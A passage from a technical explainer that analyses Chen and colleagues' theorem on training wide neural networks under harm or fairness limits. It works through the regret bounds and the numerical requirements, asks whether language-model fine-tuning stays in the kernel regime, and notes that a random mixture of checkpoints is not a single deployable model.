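The outer brackets are linearisation errors, since each compares the two models at the same weights. The output error is of order D^(3/2)/m^(1/4), the square root of D³/√m. Because λ₂ can be as large as R, the loss can rise by order R for each unit of output. So each linearisation error is at most of order R·D^(3/2)/m^(1/4).

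The middle bracket is regret in a convex problem, which the theory of online learning can bound. But that theory assumes training follows the gradient of Aₜ, and in fact it follows the gradient of Nₜ. Chen and colleagues handle the mismatch by treating the network's gradient as a biased version of the frozen model's gradient:

∇Nₜ(θₜ) = ∇Aₜ(θₜ) + βₜ

Since Aₜ is convex, it lies above its tangent at θₜ, which gives:

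Aₜ(θₜ) − Aₜ(θ) ≤ ∇Nₜ(θₜ)·(θₜ − θ) − βₜ·(θₜ − θ)

The distance argument that bounded the multiplier's regret in the two-player game also bounds the part with ∇Nₜ. Projection onto the ball does not upset it, because moving to the nearest point of a ball never increases the distance to a point inside it. Training starts at most D away from θ, so if G is the largest possible length of the gradient, the average of this part is at most:

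D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2

Choosing η = D/(G√T) makes the bound G·D/√T, which is of order R·D/√T because G is of order R. The steps use random samples, but the sampling noise mostly averages out and, with probability at least 1 − δ, adds no more than order R·D·√(ln(1/δ)/T).

The remaining part comes from the bias. Two points in the ball are at most 2D apart, so the bias costs at most 2D·‖βₜ‖ per step. It has two causes. The network's output differs slightly from the frozen model's, so the slope of the loss is slightly wrong, and some units have switched, so the gradient of the output is wrong too. Together they make ‖βₜ‖ at most of order R·D^(3/2)/m^(1/4), and multiplying by 2D gives R·D^(5/2)/m^(1/4). The weight player's average regret is therefore at most of order:

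R·D·√(ln(1/δ)/T) + R·D^(5/2)/m^(1/4)

Chen and colleagues' separate regret theorem has D^(3/2) in the width term, which omits the factor 2D that appears in their proof. Their main theorem has D^(5/2), as does the bound Cai and colleagues proved for the same network in reinforcement learning. In that bound, the radius also multiplies the gradient error.

This bound removes the need for a perfect optimiser because the weights chosen at a given step can be poor, as long as the whole sequence does nearly as well as the best fixed weights in the ball. More steps reduce the first term but leave the second unchanged, so beyond some point only a wider network or a smaller ball can improve the guarantee.

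### From three small regrets to a harm limit

The allowance ξ and the multipliers need no linearisation. The Lagrangian is convex in ξ and linear in the multipliers, so ordinary projected steps give each an average regret that shrinks as 1/√T. Let ε be the sum of the three average regrets.

When all three are small, the sequence of choices is an approximate coarse-correlated equilibrium. If any one player had instead made a single fixed choice for the whole run, its average result would have improved by at most its regret. This is much weaker than a pure equilibrium, because the players' choices may depend on one another and need not converge.

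It is still enough to enforce the limit. Let θ* be the weights with the lowest task loss among those in the ball that satisfy S(θ*) ≤ α. Let F be the average task loss of the saved models, H̄ their average harm rate and ξ̄ the average allowance. The argument has four steps:

1. Replacing the multipliers that training used with any fixed λ₁ and λ₂ between 0 and R raises the average Lagrangian by at most the multipliers' regret.
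2. Replacing H with S in the original average can only raise it, because S is at least H and multipliers are never negative.
3. Since the weights and the allowance have low regret, the resulting average is at most their combined regret above what θ* and an allowance of α would have scored against the same multipliers.
4. That score is at most f(θ*), because θ* meets the surrogate limit and the allowance equals α.

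Together these steps give:

F + λ₁(ξ̄ − α) + λ₂(H̄ − ξ̄) ≤ f(θ*) + ε

Setting both multipliers to zero gives near-optimality, F ≤ f(θ*) + ε. Setting both to R makes ξ̄ cancel, leaving F + R(H̄ − α) ≤ f(θ*) + ε. If B is the range of the task loss, this gives near-feasibility:

H̄ − α ≤ (B + ε)/R

This is the same margin-free bound as in the two-player game, except that ε now comes from gradient steps. It also applies to a mixture that picks each saved checkpoint equally often. For curved constraints, the auxiliary variables do not cancel, so Chen and colleagues bound the two gaps separately and get (L + 1)(2C + ε)/R. C bounds the size of the losses, and L bounds how fast the constraint function changes with the rates.

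### The theorem and its conditions

Putting in the three regrets gives the main theorem. Let V be the mixture's excess over the limit, H̄ − α. With probability at least 1 − 3δ − B₀/D, F − f(θ*) is at most of order:

R·L·D^(3/2)·√(ln(1/δ)/T) + R·D^(5/2)/m^(1/4)

and V is at most of order:

L·D^(3/2)·√(ln(1/δ)/T) + L·D²/R + D^(5/2)/m^(1/4)

"Of order" omits constants that do not depend on T, m, D, R or δ. L now also bounds the slopes of the losses and how fast those slopes change. When there are several limits, the bound on V applies to each constraint function, evaluated at the mixture's average rates.

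The 3δ term allows each of the three regret bounds to fail with probability at most δ because of sampling error. The B₀/D term accounts for the random start. Training inside the ball can change an output by at most D, but the starting output might already be large. Its average size is at most a constant B₀, so it exceeds D with probability at most B₀/D. If it stays below D, trained outputs stay below 2D, the range the proof relies on.

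The theorem rests on the following conditions:

- Every input has length at most 1.
- The inputs are spread out. For any plane through the origin, the share of inputs within a distance τ of it is at most a constant times τ.
- The task loss is convex in the output y, and every limited rate has a surrogate that is convex in y and lies above the true loss.
- Each constraint function is convex and increases with every rate.
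- The losses are bounded for outputs up to 2D, and the task loss, surrogates and constraint functions have slopes that are bounded and do not jump.

The spread-out condition keeps near-zero sums rare. It fails if a noticeable share of the inputs lies exactly on one plane, which happens with yes-or-no features that are often zero. The recidivism data in Chen and colleagues' experiment has features like this, so it does not strictly meet the condition.

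A harm limit meets the condition on constraint functions, since ξ − α increases linearly with ξ. The condition as written requires strict convexity, which would exclude linear functions, but Chen and colleagues' proof needs only ordinary convexity, and their fairness example is also linear. They exclude the F-score, a common measure of classifier quality, because they can't write it in the required form.

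As in the proxy-constraint game, the comparison model θ* must meet the surrogate limit, but here it must also be in the ball. The surrogate limit admits fewer weights than the true one, because S is never below H; Chen and colleagues remark the opposite. If no weights in the ball meet the surrogate limit, the theorem gives no guarantee on task loss or harm.

Chen and colleagues also concede that restricting the weights to a ball may not be practical for training neural networks. They expect their ideas to extend to deeper networks and to more than two classes, but the theorem covers neither. Fine-tuning a language model departs further from the theorem's assumptions, because the model has many layers and does not start from random weights.

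### What the earlier method could already do

Narasimhan and colleagues had already proved guarantees for two versions of the three-player game. The first needs a near-perfect optimiser, as Cotter and colleagues' theorem does. The second takes gradient steps on surrogates that must be convex in the weights, so its guarantee covers linear models but not neural networks.

In the gradient version, the multiplier cap grows in proportion to T^ω, where T is the number of steps and ω is chosen between 0 and 1/2. The violation then shrinks as T^(−ω) and the gap in task loss as T^(−(1/2 − ω)). With ω = 1/4, both shrink as T^(−1/4), so halving them takes 16 times as many steps. The result also shows that the simpler ordinary-regret method converges even when only the weights use the surrogate, a question Cotter and colleagues had left open.

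Chen and colleagues reach the same rate for neural networks if the cap grows as T^(1/4) and the width is large enough. Their bound on the task loss includes a width term multiplied by R. For that term to shrink as fast as the others, the width m must grow as T², so doubling the number of steps requires quadrupling the width.

Chen and colleagues also update ξ with a gradient step, whereas Narasimhan and colleagues use a formula to set it to its best value at every step. The gradient step is convenient, but the larger advance is the regret bound for the weights, which applies to a non-convex network without assuming that anyone can find its global minimum.

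Chen and colleagues' theorem requires the network to stay close to a linear model, which the earlier method could already handle. A developer who wanted only the guarantee could train the frozen model instead. Its surrogates are convex in the weights, so Narasimhan and colleagues' theorem would apply directly, with no error from finite width. Chen and colleagues' theorem is useful to someone who wants to train the network itself and can make it wide enough to keep the width terms small.

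## What does the near-feasibility bound promise, term by term?

If we drop the logarithm and the constant L, the theorem says that the mixture's excess over its harm limit is at most:

V ≤ constant × [D^(3/2)/√T + D²/R + D^(5/2)/m^(1/4)]

*Provably Training Neural Network Classifiers under Fairness Constraints* (Chen, Wang and Kolar, 2021), an earlier version of the same paper, states the bound with these three terms. Neither version gives the constant, so the bound can't be evaluated numerically. Setting the constant to one is only an illustration, but it shows roughly what network size and training length the bound requires.

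### Steps, cap and width

The term D^(3/2)/√T is the error left after T training steps, which the developer can reduce by training longer. Each step draws one new example for the task and one for each limited rate, so 10 million steps under a single harm limit use 10 million requests that a person or an automated system has judged. A developer can reuse a smaller dataset instead, but then the theorem bounds the harm rate only on that dataset.

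The term D²/R comes from capping the multiplier. The cap keeps the penalty on excess harm finite, so the mixture may exceed the harm limit if doing so lowers the task loss enough. D² is a worst-case bound on how much the task loss can improve, given that outputs can be as large as 2D. Chen and colleagues call this term the main disadvantage of their result because it vanishes only as R goes to infinity. They suggest sequential quadratic programming, which solves a series of simpler constrained problems, as a possible way to avoid it.

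In practice the cap may cost much less than D²/R. The inequality behind the theorem is F + R·V ≤ f(θ) + ε, and it holds for any weights θ in the ball that meet the surrogate limit. Common task losses are never negative, so:

V ≤ (f(θ) + ε)/R

A developer who knows of one such model with a task loss of 0.3 can replace D²/R with 0.3/R. A cap of 30 then adds only one percentage point.

The last term, D^(5/2)/m^(1/4), is the linearisation error. It depends on the width m, which the developer fixes before training starts.

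### What the numbers come to

Suppose a developer wants each of the three terms to be at most 0.01, with the constant set to one. The first two rows of the table give the smallest values that achieve this. The values in the last two rows also bring each term of the task-loss bound down to 0.01.

| What the bound must control | D | R | T | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm only | 1 | 100 | 10⁴ | 10⁸ |
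| Harm only | 10 | 10⁴ | 10⁷ | 10¹⁸ |
| Harm and task loss | 1 | 100 | 10⁸ | 10¹⁶ |
| Harm and task loss | 10 | 10⁴ | 10¹⁵ | 10³⁴ |

A network with 10¹⁸ units would have at least a million times as many weights as a trillion-weight model, and the guarantee would still be fairly loose. Three terms of 0.01 add up to three percentage points, so a developer with a 1% limit could promise only a harm rate of at most 4%. Keeping the total excess to 0.1 percentage points, even at D = 1, requires 9 million steps, a cap of 3,000 and a width of about 8 × 10¹³.

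The last two rows need so much more because a high cap harms the guarantee on task loss, which is:

F − f(θ*) ≤ constant × R × [D^(3/2)/√T + D^(5/2)/m^(1/4)]

In the second row, the bracket is 0.02 and R is 10⁴, so the mixture's task loss could be up to 200 higher than the comparison model θ*'s. The hinge loss, which Chen and colleagues use as their example, cannot exceed 21 when outputs stay below 20. The bound therefore guarantees nothing about task performance, and even a filter that blocks every request would satisfy it.

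Raising the cap R always tightens the bound on harm, but it loosens the bound on task loss unless the developer also adds training steps and width. The task-loss bound loosens because the gradient can grow in proportion to R. The theorem therefore uses a smaller step size, proportional to 1/√R, and training takes longer to settle. The harm bound avoids this problem because its proof divides the players' total regret by R, which cancels the growth.

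Having a model that is below the limits by some margin can sometimes end this conflict. Narasimhan and colleagues keep the cap fixed in the version of their method that has such a model and a near-perfect optimiser.

Chen and colleagues ran their experiments with D = 10, m = 201 and R = 1. With the constant still at one, the cap term is 100 and the width term is about 84. A rate cannot exceed its limit by more than 1, so the bound rules nothing out at these settings. The constant would have to be below about 1/184 to change that. Replacing D²/R with the tighter f(θ)/R would shrink the cap term but not the width term. The trained classifiers may still have kept their limits, but if they did, the theorem can't be the reason.

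Using a constant of 1 in the width term seems to understate the width required. If the constant in the share of switching units is 1, as in the earlier table of linearisation errors, and the slope of the loss changes by at most 1 per unit of output, the output error is up to 2D^(3/2)/m^(1/4). The biased gradient multiplies this error by 2D, which already makes the width term's constant 4. Because the term shrinks with the fourth root of the width, a constant of 4 multiplies the required width by 4^4 = 256.

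### How likely the guarantee is to hold

Shrinking the ball from D = 10 to D = 1 gives much better numbers but lowers the probability with which the theorem is guaranteed to hold. That probability is at least 1 − 3δ − B₀/D, where B₀ is the bound on the average starting output. The proof allows B₀ = 1. With that value, the lower bound on the probability is negative at D = 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing, while at D = 10 and δ = 1% it is 87%.

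Reducing B₀/D to 1% takes D = 100. Keeping the three error terms at 0.01 then requires a cap of 10⁶, a width of 10²⁸ and 10¹⁰ steps. Making δ small adds much less to these requirements, because δ enters only through a logarithm. At δ = 1%, the factor √ln(1/δ) that the simplified bound omits is about 2.1, which 4.6 times as many steps would offset.

Much of the trouble with D comes from a crude step in the proof. Chen and colleagues use Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be large using nothing but its average. In a wide network, the starting output for a given input is roughly normally distributed, with a standard deviation of at most 1/√(2d) for d input features. With ten features that is about 0.22, and the chance of an output larger than 1 is below one in 100,000. A developer could also just measure the starting outputs and draw new weights if they are too large.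 (The earlier version of the paper had no B₀/D in its probability, because it bounded every output by D without allowing for where the output started.)

For the width term, Chen and colleagues bound the linearisation error on average over random starting weights as well as over inputs, so the error for a particular network may exceed the bound.

The guarantee covers only the average over every set of weights that training passed through, including the early ones. If the harm rate is 50% during the first 1% of steps, those checkpoints add half a percentage point to the mixture's rate. The final checkpoint could be better or worse than the average, and we can't tell which from the theorem. Cotter and colleagues saw several cases in their experiments where the last set of weights was worse on every measure than the best set from the same run.

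### A harmless model can fail the surrogate limit

The bound on task loss compares the mixture with θ*, the best model in the ball that meets the surrogate limit S(θ) ≤ α. This limit can exclude very good models.

The request filter from the previous section blocks a request when its output y is negative. Its surrogate is max(0, 1 + y) for harmful requests and zero for the rest. Suppose 10% of requests are harmful and the filter gives each of them an output of −0.5. It blocks them all, so its harm rate is zero. But each harmful request still scores 0.5 on the surrogate, so the surrogate averages 5% over all requests, and the filter does not count as feasible under a 1% limit. To qualify, it would have to lower its outputs for harmful requests to about −0.9, and it might then also block some harmless requests that look similar.

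If the ball is small, it may contain no qualifying filter. In a wide network, about half the units are on for any given input, so the gradient of the output has norm at most about 0.7. Training within a ball of radius 1 can therefore lower an output by only about 0.7. If the outputs start near zero, every harmful request scores at least 0.3 on the surrogate, and the surrogate average cannot fall below about 3%. The theorem then gives no guarantee about harm or task loss.

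This is a second reason why this filter cannot attain the D = 1 rows in the table. A steeper surrogate, such as max(0, 1 + 10y), would let small negative outputs qualify, but it would also increase L and therefore the errors.

### Two errors in the paper

Chen and colleagues appear to have this comparison backwards in a remark after their equilibrium result (Proposition 4 in the revised paper). They write that every model meeting the true limit also meets the surrogate limit, but only the reverse is true, as the filter above shows.

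The mistake makes the theorem sound stronger than it is. The model θ* can be much worse than the best model that truly meets the limit, and the theorem does not bound the difference. If the surrogate limit admitted more models, θ* would be at least as good as that best model, and the mixture would be nearly as good. The mistake does not affect the formal statement, which names the surrogate limit.

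The other problem is that the revised paper treats the width term inconsistently. The paper first bounds each player's regret and then combines the regrets into the final bounds. The stated bound on the weight player's regret includes a width term that grows with R³, although the appendix derives R² for that term, and the final bounds don't include the extra powers of R.

Taken at face value, these powers would be ruinous. The proof divides the regret by R to bound the harm, so R³ would leave a factor of R² in the width term. At D = 1 and R = 100, keeping that term at 0.01 would require the following widths:

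| Power of R in the weight player's regret | Width term in the harm bound | Required width |
|---|---|---|
| R³, as in the theorem | R²/m^(1/4) | 10²⁴ |
| R², as in the appendix | R/m^(1/4) | 10¹⁶ |
| R, as the final bound implies | 1/m^(1/4) | 10⁸ |

The last row is correct. The appendix has an extra power of R because its gradient bias squares a factor of order R that should appear only once. It also omits the factor 2D. Correcting both errors gives R·D^(5/2)/m^(1/4), and dividing by R gives the width term that Chen and colleagues print in the final bound. Their earlier version also had a single R here. The errors therefore don't affect the final bounds, and a developer has no reason to plan for 10²⁴ units.

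### What a developer can use

Some conclusions hold whatever the constant is. Halving all three terms requires twice the cap, four times the steps and 16 times the width. Doubling the radius of the ball with the terms unchanged requires four times the cap, eight times the steps and about 1,000 times the width. These ratios can help when choosing settings, but they describe the bound, and the actual harm rate may respond quite differently.

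The bound doesn't give a developer a percentage to put in a contract, because its constant hasn't been worked out. With a 1% limit and three terms of 0.01 each, the guaranteed harm rate is at most 1% plus three percentage points times the constant. If the constant were 0.1, the developer could promise a rate of 1.3%. If it were 10, the lowest rate they could promise would be 31%. Working out the constant would require following it through every step of the proof and measuring how the inputs are spread, and the calculation for the width term suggests that it would be well above one. It is much easier to estimate the harm rate by counting harmful replies in a fresh sample from the finished system, and this works regardless of the network's width or training method.

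## Are large language models overparameterised in the sense the theorem needs?

The proof also requires the kernel regime, in which the network stays nearly linear in its weights, so working out the constant would not be enough to show that the bound applies to a language model. People routinely call large language models overparameterised, but they usually don't mean that the models are in this regime.

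### Three meanings of one word

Chen and colleagues use "overparameterised" to mean wide enough for the kernel regime. In everyday machine learning it usually means having more weights than training examples, so that a model can fit its data exactly. It can also mean able to represent nearly any distribution over outputs. The parametrisation gap ν, from the later duality theory, measures how far a model falls short of that.

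A network can be in the kernel regime even if it has fewer weights than training examples. For example, a two-layer network with 10⁸ units and ten inputs has 10⁹ weights. If a developer trains it on 10¹⁰ examples and keeps the weights in a small ball around their initial values, it can still be in the kernel regime.

Take a model with a single weight θ that answers one prompt and gives the harmful reply with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ³)). It can produce any probability strictly between 0 and 1, so it can represent practically any distribution over two replies. But the probability's slope at θ = 0 is zero, so the linearisation there gives 50% for every θ. At θ = 2, the true probability is above 99.9%.

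Language models show the same split. Llama-3.1-8B has about 5 million weights for each of the 1,600 examples in the fine-tuning runs that opened this subject, so it easily has more weights than examples. Yet its last layer computes scores for about 128,000 tokens from only 4,096 numbers. The possible score vectors fill a 4,096-dimensional slice of a much larger space, and most next-token distributions lie outside it. (That may not matter if the useful distributions lie close to the slice.)

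A very wide network isn't necessarily in the kernel regime, where features stay fixed during training. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains that an infinitely wide network can either keep its features fixed or learn new ones, depending on how its initialisation scale and learning rate change with width. In practice, networks often operate far from the fixed-feature limit.

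### Real widths against the theorem's

Meta and Alibaba publish the dimensions of their open models, but the makers of the strongest closed models do not. The closest counterpart to the theorem's m is the number of units in each layer's feed-forward block, the part of a transformer layer that most resembles a two-layer network. The last column gives the width term D^(5/2)/m^(1/4) using that number for m, with D and the unknown constant both set to 1.

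| Model | Feed-forward width | Pretraining tokens per weight | Width term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14,336 | about 1,900 | 9.1 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 12,288 | about 4,400 | 9.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 53,248 | about 39 | 6.6 points |

An extra term of 6.6 points is already too large for a 1% harm limit, and a radius of 10 would multiply it by 316. Even if we counted all 6.7 million feed-forward units in the largest model's 126 layers as one layer, the term would be about 2 points. Keeping it at 1 point takes 10⁸ units.

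Whether a model has more weights than examples depends on the stage of training. In pretraining, all three models saw many more tokens than they have weights. Fine-tuning usually reverses this, even with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which freeze the original weight matrices and train a small correction to each. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses adapters on Llama-3-8B with about 0.5% as many weights as the full model, or roughly 40 million. In a run with 1,600 examples, that is 25,000 weights per example.

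None of this proves that a language model leaves the kernel regime. The width condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it comes from a worst-case bound. A pretrained model might behave almost linearly for other reasons, for instance because fine-tuning requires only small changes to it.

### Does fine-tuning behave like its linearisation?

This can be tested directly. Take the pretrained weights θ⁰ and the fine-tuned weights θ, and compare the fine-tuned model's outputs with the linear prediction:

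z_lin(x) = z(θ⁰; x) + ∇z(θ⁰; x)·(θ − θ⁰)

Here z stands for the scores, or logits, that the model turns into token probabilities.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, did an early version of this test on RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-weight model that fills in missing words. They fine-tuned it on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label, repeating each with five different sets of examples. To count as kernel behaviour, a run had to pass three checks:

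- A predictor built from the starting kernel reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance.
- The linearised model recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning.
- The kernel's entries changed by less than 2.0 on average, relative to their original size.

Eight of the 14 tasks passed consistently. The wording of the task mattered a lot. On some tasks, the starting kernel and fine-tuning were up to 16 points apart, but the gap shrank to 3 points or less when the task included a sensible blank to fill in, such as "It was [great/terrible]" after a film review.

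These checks are much looser than a harm limit needs. A linearised model passes even if it misses half the improvement, and a kernel passes even if its entries have changed, on average, by more than their original size. Malladi and colleagues say they chose the thresholds by hand and urge readers to look at the underlying numbers. For news classification, the starting kernel could solve the task, but training left the kernel regime at the learning rate that gave the best results with Adam, the standard optimiser for language models. A developer who tunes for performance may also leave the kernel regime without noticing.

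More recently, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned larger models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, with adapters on financial sentiment analysis. The kernel changed during training, but its cosine similarity to the starting kernel stayed above 0.99. They prove that training then follows the path given by the starting kernel, at a varying speed, apart from a perturbation. If the similarity is 1 − e, the perturbation is at most √(2e)/(1 − e) of a bound on the size of the main term. At a similarity of 0.99 that is 14%, which is accurate enough for their purpose of choosing useful training data, but not obviously accurate enough to guarantee a 1% harm rate.

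The sharpest contrast comes from Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. They took public models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, or by supervised training on example answers, and measured the KL divergence between each model and its linearisation. (KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate.)

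| Fine-tuned model | Method | KL divergence | Weights left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | Reinforcement | 0.042 | 79.9% |
| Polaris-4B-Preview | Reinforcement | 0.052 | 79.3% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | Reinforcement | 0.06 | 53.8% |
| DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview | Reinforcement | 0.125 | 45.5% |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Supervised | 12.73 | 2.8% |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Supervised | 17.946 | 69.5% |

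The linearisation is useless for the two supervised models. Klear-Reasoner ended up furthest from its linearisation even though it left more of its weights unchanged than two of the reinforcement-learning models did. However, both supervised runs turned a base model into a reasoning model, which is a much bigger change than teaching a chat model to answer a bank's customers. The size of that change probably explains much of the difference between these runs and the adapter runs of Wang and colleagues, which were also supervised.

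The reinforcement-learning results are encouraging, since methods that limit harm often use reinforcement learning. But even a small divergence can allow a change in probability that is large compared with a harm limit. By Pinsker's inequality, the two models' probabilities for any event differ by at most √(KL/2), so a divergence of 0.05 allows a difference of up to about 16 percentage points on a single token. The actual difference may be far smaller, but the measured divergence isn't enough to show that.

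Long training can also end the linear behaviour. When Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct only on hard mathematics problems and extended the run from 512 to 2,048 steps, the linear approximation began to break down. The model got better at problems the original model could not solve and worse at easy ones. If a harm limit requires behaviour the pretrained model doesn't have, training may have to leave the kernel regime to meet it.

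Stable features also don't guarantee a stable harm rate. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, benign fine-tuning often weakened refusals while leaving the models' internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests almost intact.

### Would keeping the weights close help?

The theorem applies to weights kept in a ball, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't ensure. A natural fix is to add a penalty that pulls the weights back towards their pretrained values. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) tests this with adapters on RoBERTa-base. Here are some of the results for SST-2, the task of judging whether film reviews are positive.

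| Penalty strength | Distance moved | KL divergence from linearised model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.519 | 0.540 | 91.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.560 | 93.0% |
| 10 | 0.336 | 0.433 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.292 | 0.320 | 89.3% |

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that the penalty brings the two models closer together with little loss of accuracy. The general trend supports this, but the effect is modest. A penalty strength of 10 cut the distance moved by 87% but the divergence by only 20%, and a strength of 0.5 slightly increased the divergence. On a second task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, the divergence fell from 0.210 to 0.138 at a strength of 10, though again not steadily.

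Their theory bounds how far the weights can move, however long training lasts, but its bound on the gap between the two models' outputs keeps growing with training time, so this guarantee weakens. The theory also assumes squared loss and plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments use cross-entropy loss and AdamW, a version of Adam.

In the theorem's network, moving the weights by 1 changes an output by at most 1, but the same distance could change an output much more in a transformer. Comparing these distances with the theorem's D therefore doesn't show that D = 1 is realistic.

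### What breaks in the proof

The regret proof relies on the loss being nearly convex in the weights, so that the gradient at the current weights gives information about the loss at distant ones. If the network's output is nonlinear in the weights, the loss can have several local minima, and the gradient near one doesn't indicate how low the loss is at another.

In the theorem, the two linearisation errors and the gradient bias shrink as the network gets wider, but for a particular language model they are fixed.

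Suppose the output error is at most 0.05 everywhere in the ball, the loss changes by at most 1 per unit of output, and the gradient bias is at most 0.05 per unit of multiplier. With D = 1 and a large multiplier cap, the two linearisation errors add 0.05 each to the bound on excess harm and the bias adds 2 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.1, for a total of 20 percentage points. Training longer doesn't help, because the bias recurs at every step.

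The experiments above also measure the linearisation's accuracy only at the weights that training reached. The proof needs it to be accurate at the comparison weights too. These are the best feasible weights in the ball, and nobody knows where they are. A run can look linear because it stayed in a small region, even if there are much better weights farther away, where the linearisation is no longer accurate.

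### What survives is local regret

Hallak, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2021) explain in *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Non-Convex Learning via a Proximal-Gradient Approach* that first-order methods, such as gradient descent, cannot guarantee low ordinary regret when losses are non-convex. Competing with the best fixed choice in hindsight would require solving general non-convex problems, which are intractable even when the loss never changes.

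They use local regret instead, building on earlier work by Hazan and colleagues. Local regret drops the comparison with distant weights and asks only whether a small projected step from the current weights would still go anywhere. Let Sₜ be the average of the last w losses. (This S is not the surrogate average used earlier.) For weights confined to an allowed set, define the residual as:

rₜ = [θₜ − Π(θₜ − η∇Sₜ(θₜ))] / η

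The residual is zero exactly when θₜ is a stationary point, where no small allowed move improves Sₜ to first order. Local regret is the sum of ‖rₜ‖² over all T steps. Without the averaging, an adversary could supply a new loss at each step that is steep at the current weights and flat elsewhere.

Hallak and colleagues give a method whose local regret is at most of order T/w², the best possible rate. The average squared residual is then of order 1/w², so with a window of w = 100 steps it is about 0.0001 times a constant. If the losses are random samples from one fixed distribution, a randomly chosen set of weights from the run is near-stationary on average. Unlike ordinary training, the method accepts each new set of weights only after taking steps on the averaged loss until the residual is small.

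In the game over a harm limit, the Lagrangian is linear in the multiplier, so averaging it over a window gives the Lagrangian at the window's average multiplier. Low local regret therefore means that the weights are usually close to a stationary point of f + λH, where λ is a recent average of the multiplier.

Such a point can still violate the limit. Take one weight θ between −1 and 3, with:

f(θ) = θ²/20

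H(θ) = 0.05 + 0.02·(θ⁴/4 − 4θ³/3 + 3θ²/2)

The harm rate is 5% at θ = 0, rises to 5.8% at θ = 1 and falls to 0.5% at θ = 3. With a limit of 1%, weights near 3 are feasible. The slope of the Lagrangian is:

θ/10 + 0.02·λ·θ(θ − 1)(θ − 3)

This is zero at θ = 0 for every λ. It is positive between 0 and 1 and negative below 0, so small gradient steps from any start below 1 lead to θ = 0. The harm rate there is five times the limit, so the multiplier rises to its cap. A higher cap makes the problem worse, because a larger λ steepens the slope on both sides of θ = 0.

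Once both players have settled, neither has any local regret, but ordinary regret would reveal the problem. With λ fixed at a cap of 100, the Lagrangian is 4 at θ = 0 and −0.05 at θ = 3, so the weight player's average regret is at least 4.05. The developer would at least see a warning, because the multiplier would be stuck at its cap. A model with billions of weights has many more directions out of such a valley, and gradient noise may help it escape, but low local regret doesn't guarantee that it will.

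### A generator is not a classifier

Chen and colleagues train their classifier on a fixed distribution of inputs, so training changes only its decisions. Training a language model also changes the distribution of replies that the judge evaluates, because the model writes them.

The two-player theory can handle this because it allows H to be any function of the weights, but the convexity argument cannot. Suppose there are only two replies, one harmful, and let z be the harmful reply's score minus the other's. The probability of harm is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is 50% at z = 0, 88% at z = 2 and 98% at z = 4. A convex function with the same values at z = 0 and z = 4 could be no higher than 74% at z = 2. So H is not convex in z, and it would not be convex in the weights even if z were linear in them.

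Small errors also compound over long replies, because a reply's probability is the product of its token probabilities. If the linearised model makes each token of a 100-token reply 5% too likely, it makes the whole reply about 130 times too likely. We can therefore infer little about the probability of an entire harmful reply from close agreement on single tokens, as in the reinforcement-learning models above.

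The developer can restore convexity by choosing one fixed refusal for the model to give to every harmful request. If the model gives it with probability p, the chance of a harmful reply is at most 1 − p, which is never more than −ln p, the ordinary training loss on that refusal. This loss is convex in the logits, and the developer can compute it on fixed data, so it is a valid surrogate. If 10% of requests are harmful and the others always get harmless replies, a 1% limit on the surrogate requires p to be about 90.5% for a typical harmful request. That seems achievable, but the surrogate counts every other safe answer as a violation, including a refusal in slightly different words or a kind reply to someone in distress.

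### Which mismatches look repairable?

Existing results partly cover deep networks. Chen and colleagues point out that networks with many layers also become linear as they get wider, and the theorem of Malladi and colleagues covers transformers, including those that start from pretrained weights. But that theorem describes the limit of infinite width and gives no error bound for a width of 14,336.

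It also requires the task to be "natural" for the pretrained model, meaning that an infinitely wide version would already solve it from the prompt alone. This condition is much more likely to hold when a developer's chat model already does the job well and refuses harmful requests than when the developer needs to change the model's behaviour. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) instead proves a linearisation result around pretrained weights for fully connected networks above some width M, which the theorem does not specify.

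Projection is the easiest mismatch to fix, since it only adds a simple rescaling to each step. The optimiser is harder to fix, because Adam rescales each weight's step using past gradients. Malladi and colleagues derive a kernel for Adam's early steps, but cite concurrent work finding that no kernel describes Adam in general when batches are large. A developer could use plain gradient steps instead. On Malladi and colleagues' prompted tasks, plain steps came within 4 points of Adam, though the tasks were small and simple.

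That leaves the linearisation error, which no known change to the training procedure removes from a real language model. As with the two-layer network, a developer could avoid it by fine-tuning and deploying the linearised model instead. With the fixed-refusal surrogate and projected gradient steps, the usual regret bound would then apply at any width.

Task performance would suffer, possibly by a lot. Predictors built from the starting kernel give a rough idea of how much, because they can use only the features that the pretrained model already has. With 64 examples per label, Malladi and colleagues' kernel predictors scored 89.2% on film reviews, against 89.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. On sorting questions by type, they scored 77.8%, against 93.2% for fine-tuning.

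## Can a single checkpoint be deployed?

Even if a network met every condition of the theorem, the guarantee would cover only a system that keeps the weights from all T training steps and, as Chen and colleagues describe it, picks one set uniformly at random for each input. It would not cover any single set of weights, and developers normally deploy one model, usually the last.

Suppose training produces one checkpoint with a harm rate of 0% and another with a rate of 4%. A system that randomly sends three quarters of requests to the first and a quarter to the second has a harm rate of 0.75 × 0% + 0.25 × 4% = 1%. This meets a 1% limit, but the second checkpoint's harm rate is four times that limit, and someone who sends the same request ten times has a 94% chance of reaching it at least once. The developer could prevent this by assigning each user to one checkpoint, but then a quarter of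 users would always have the 4% model.

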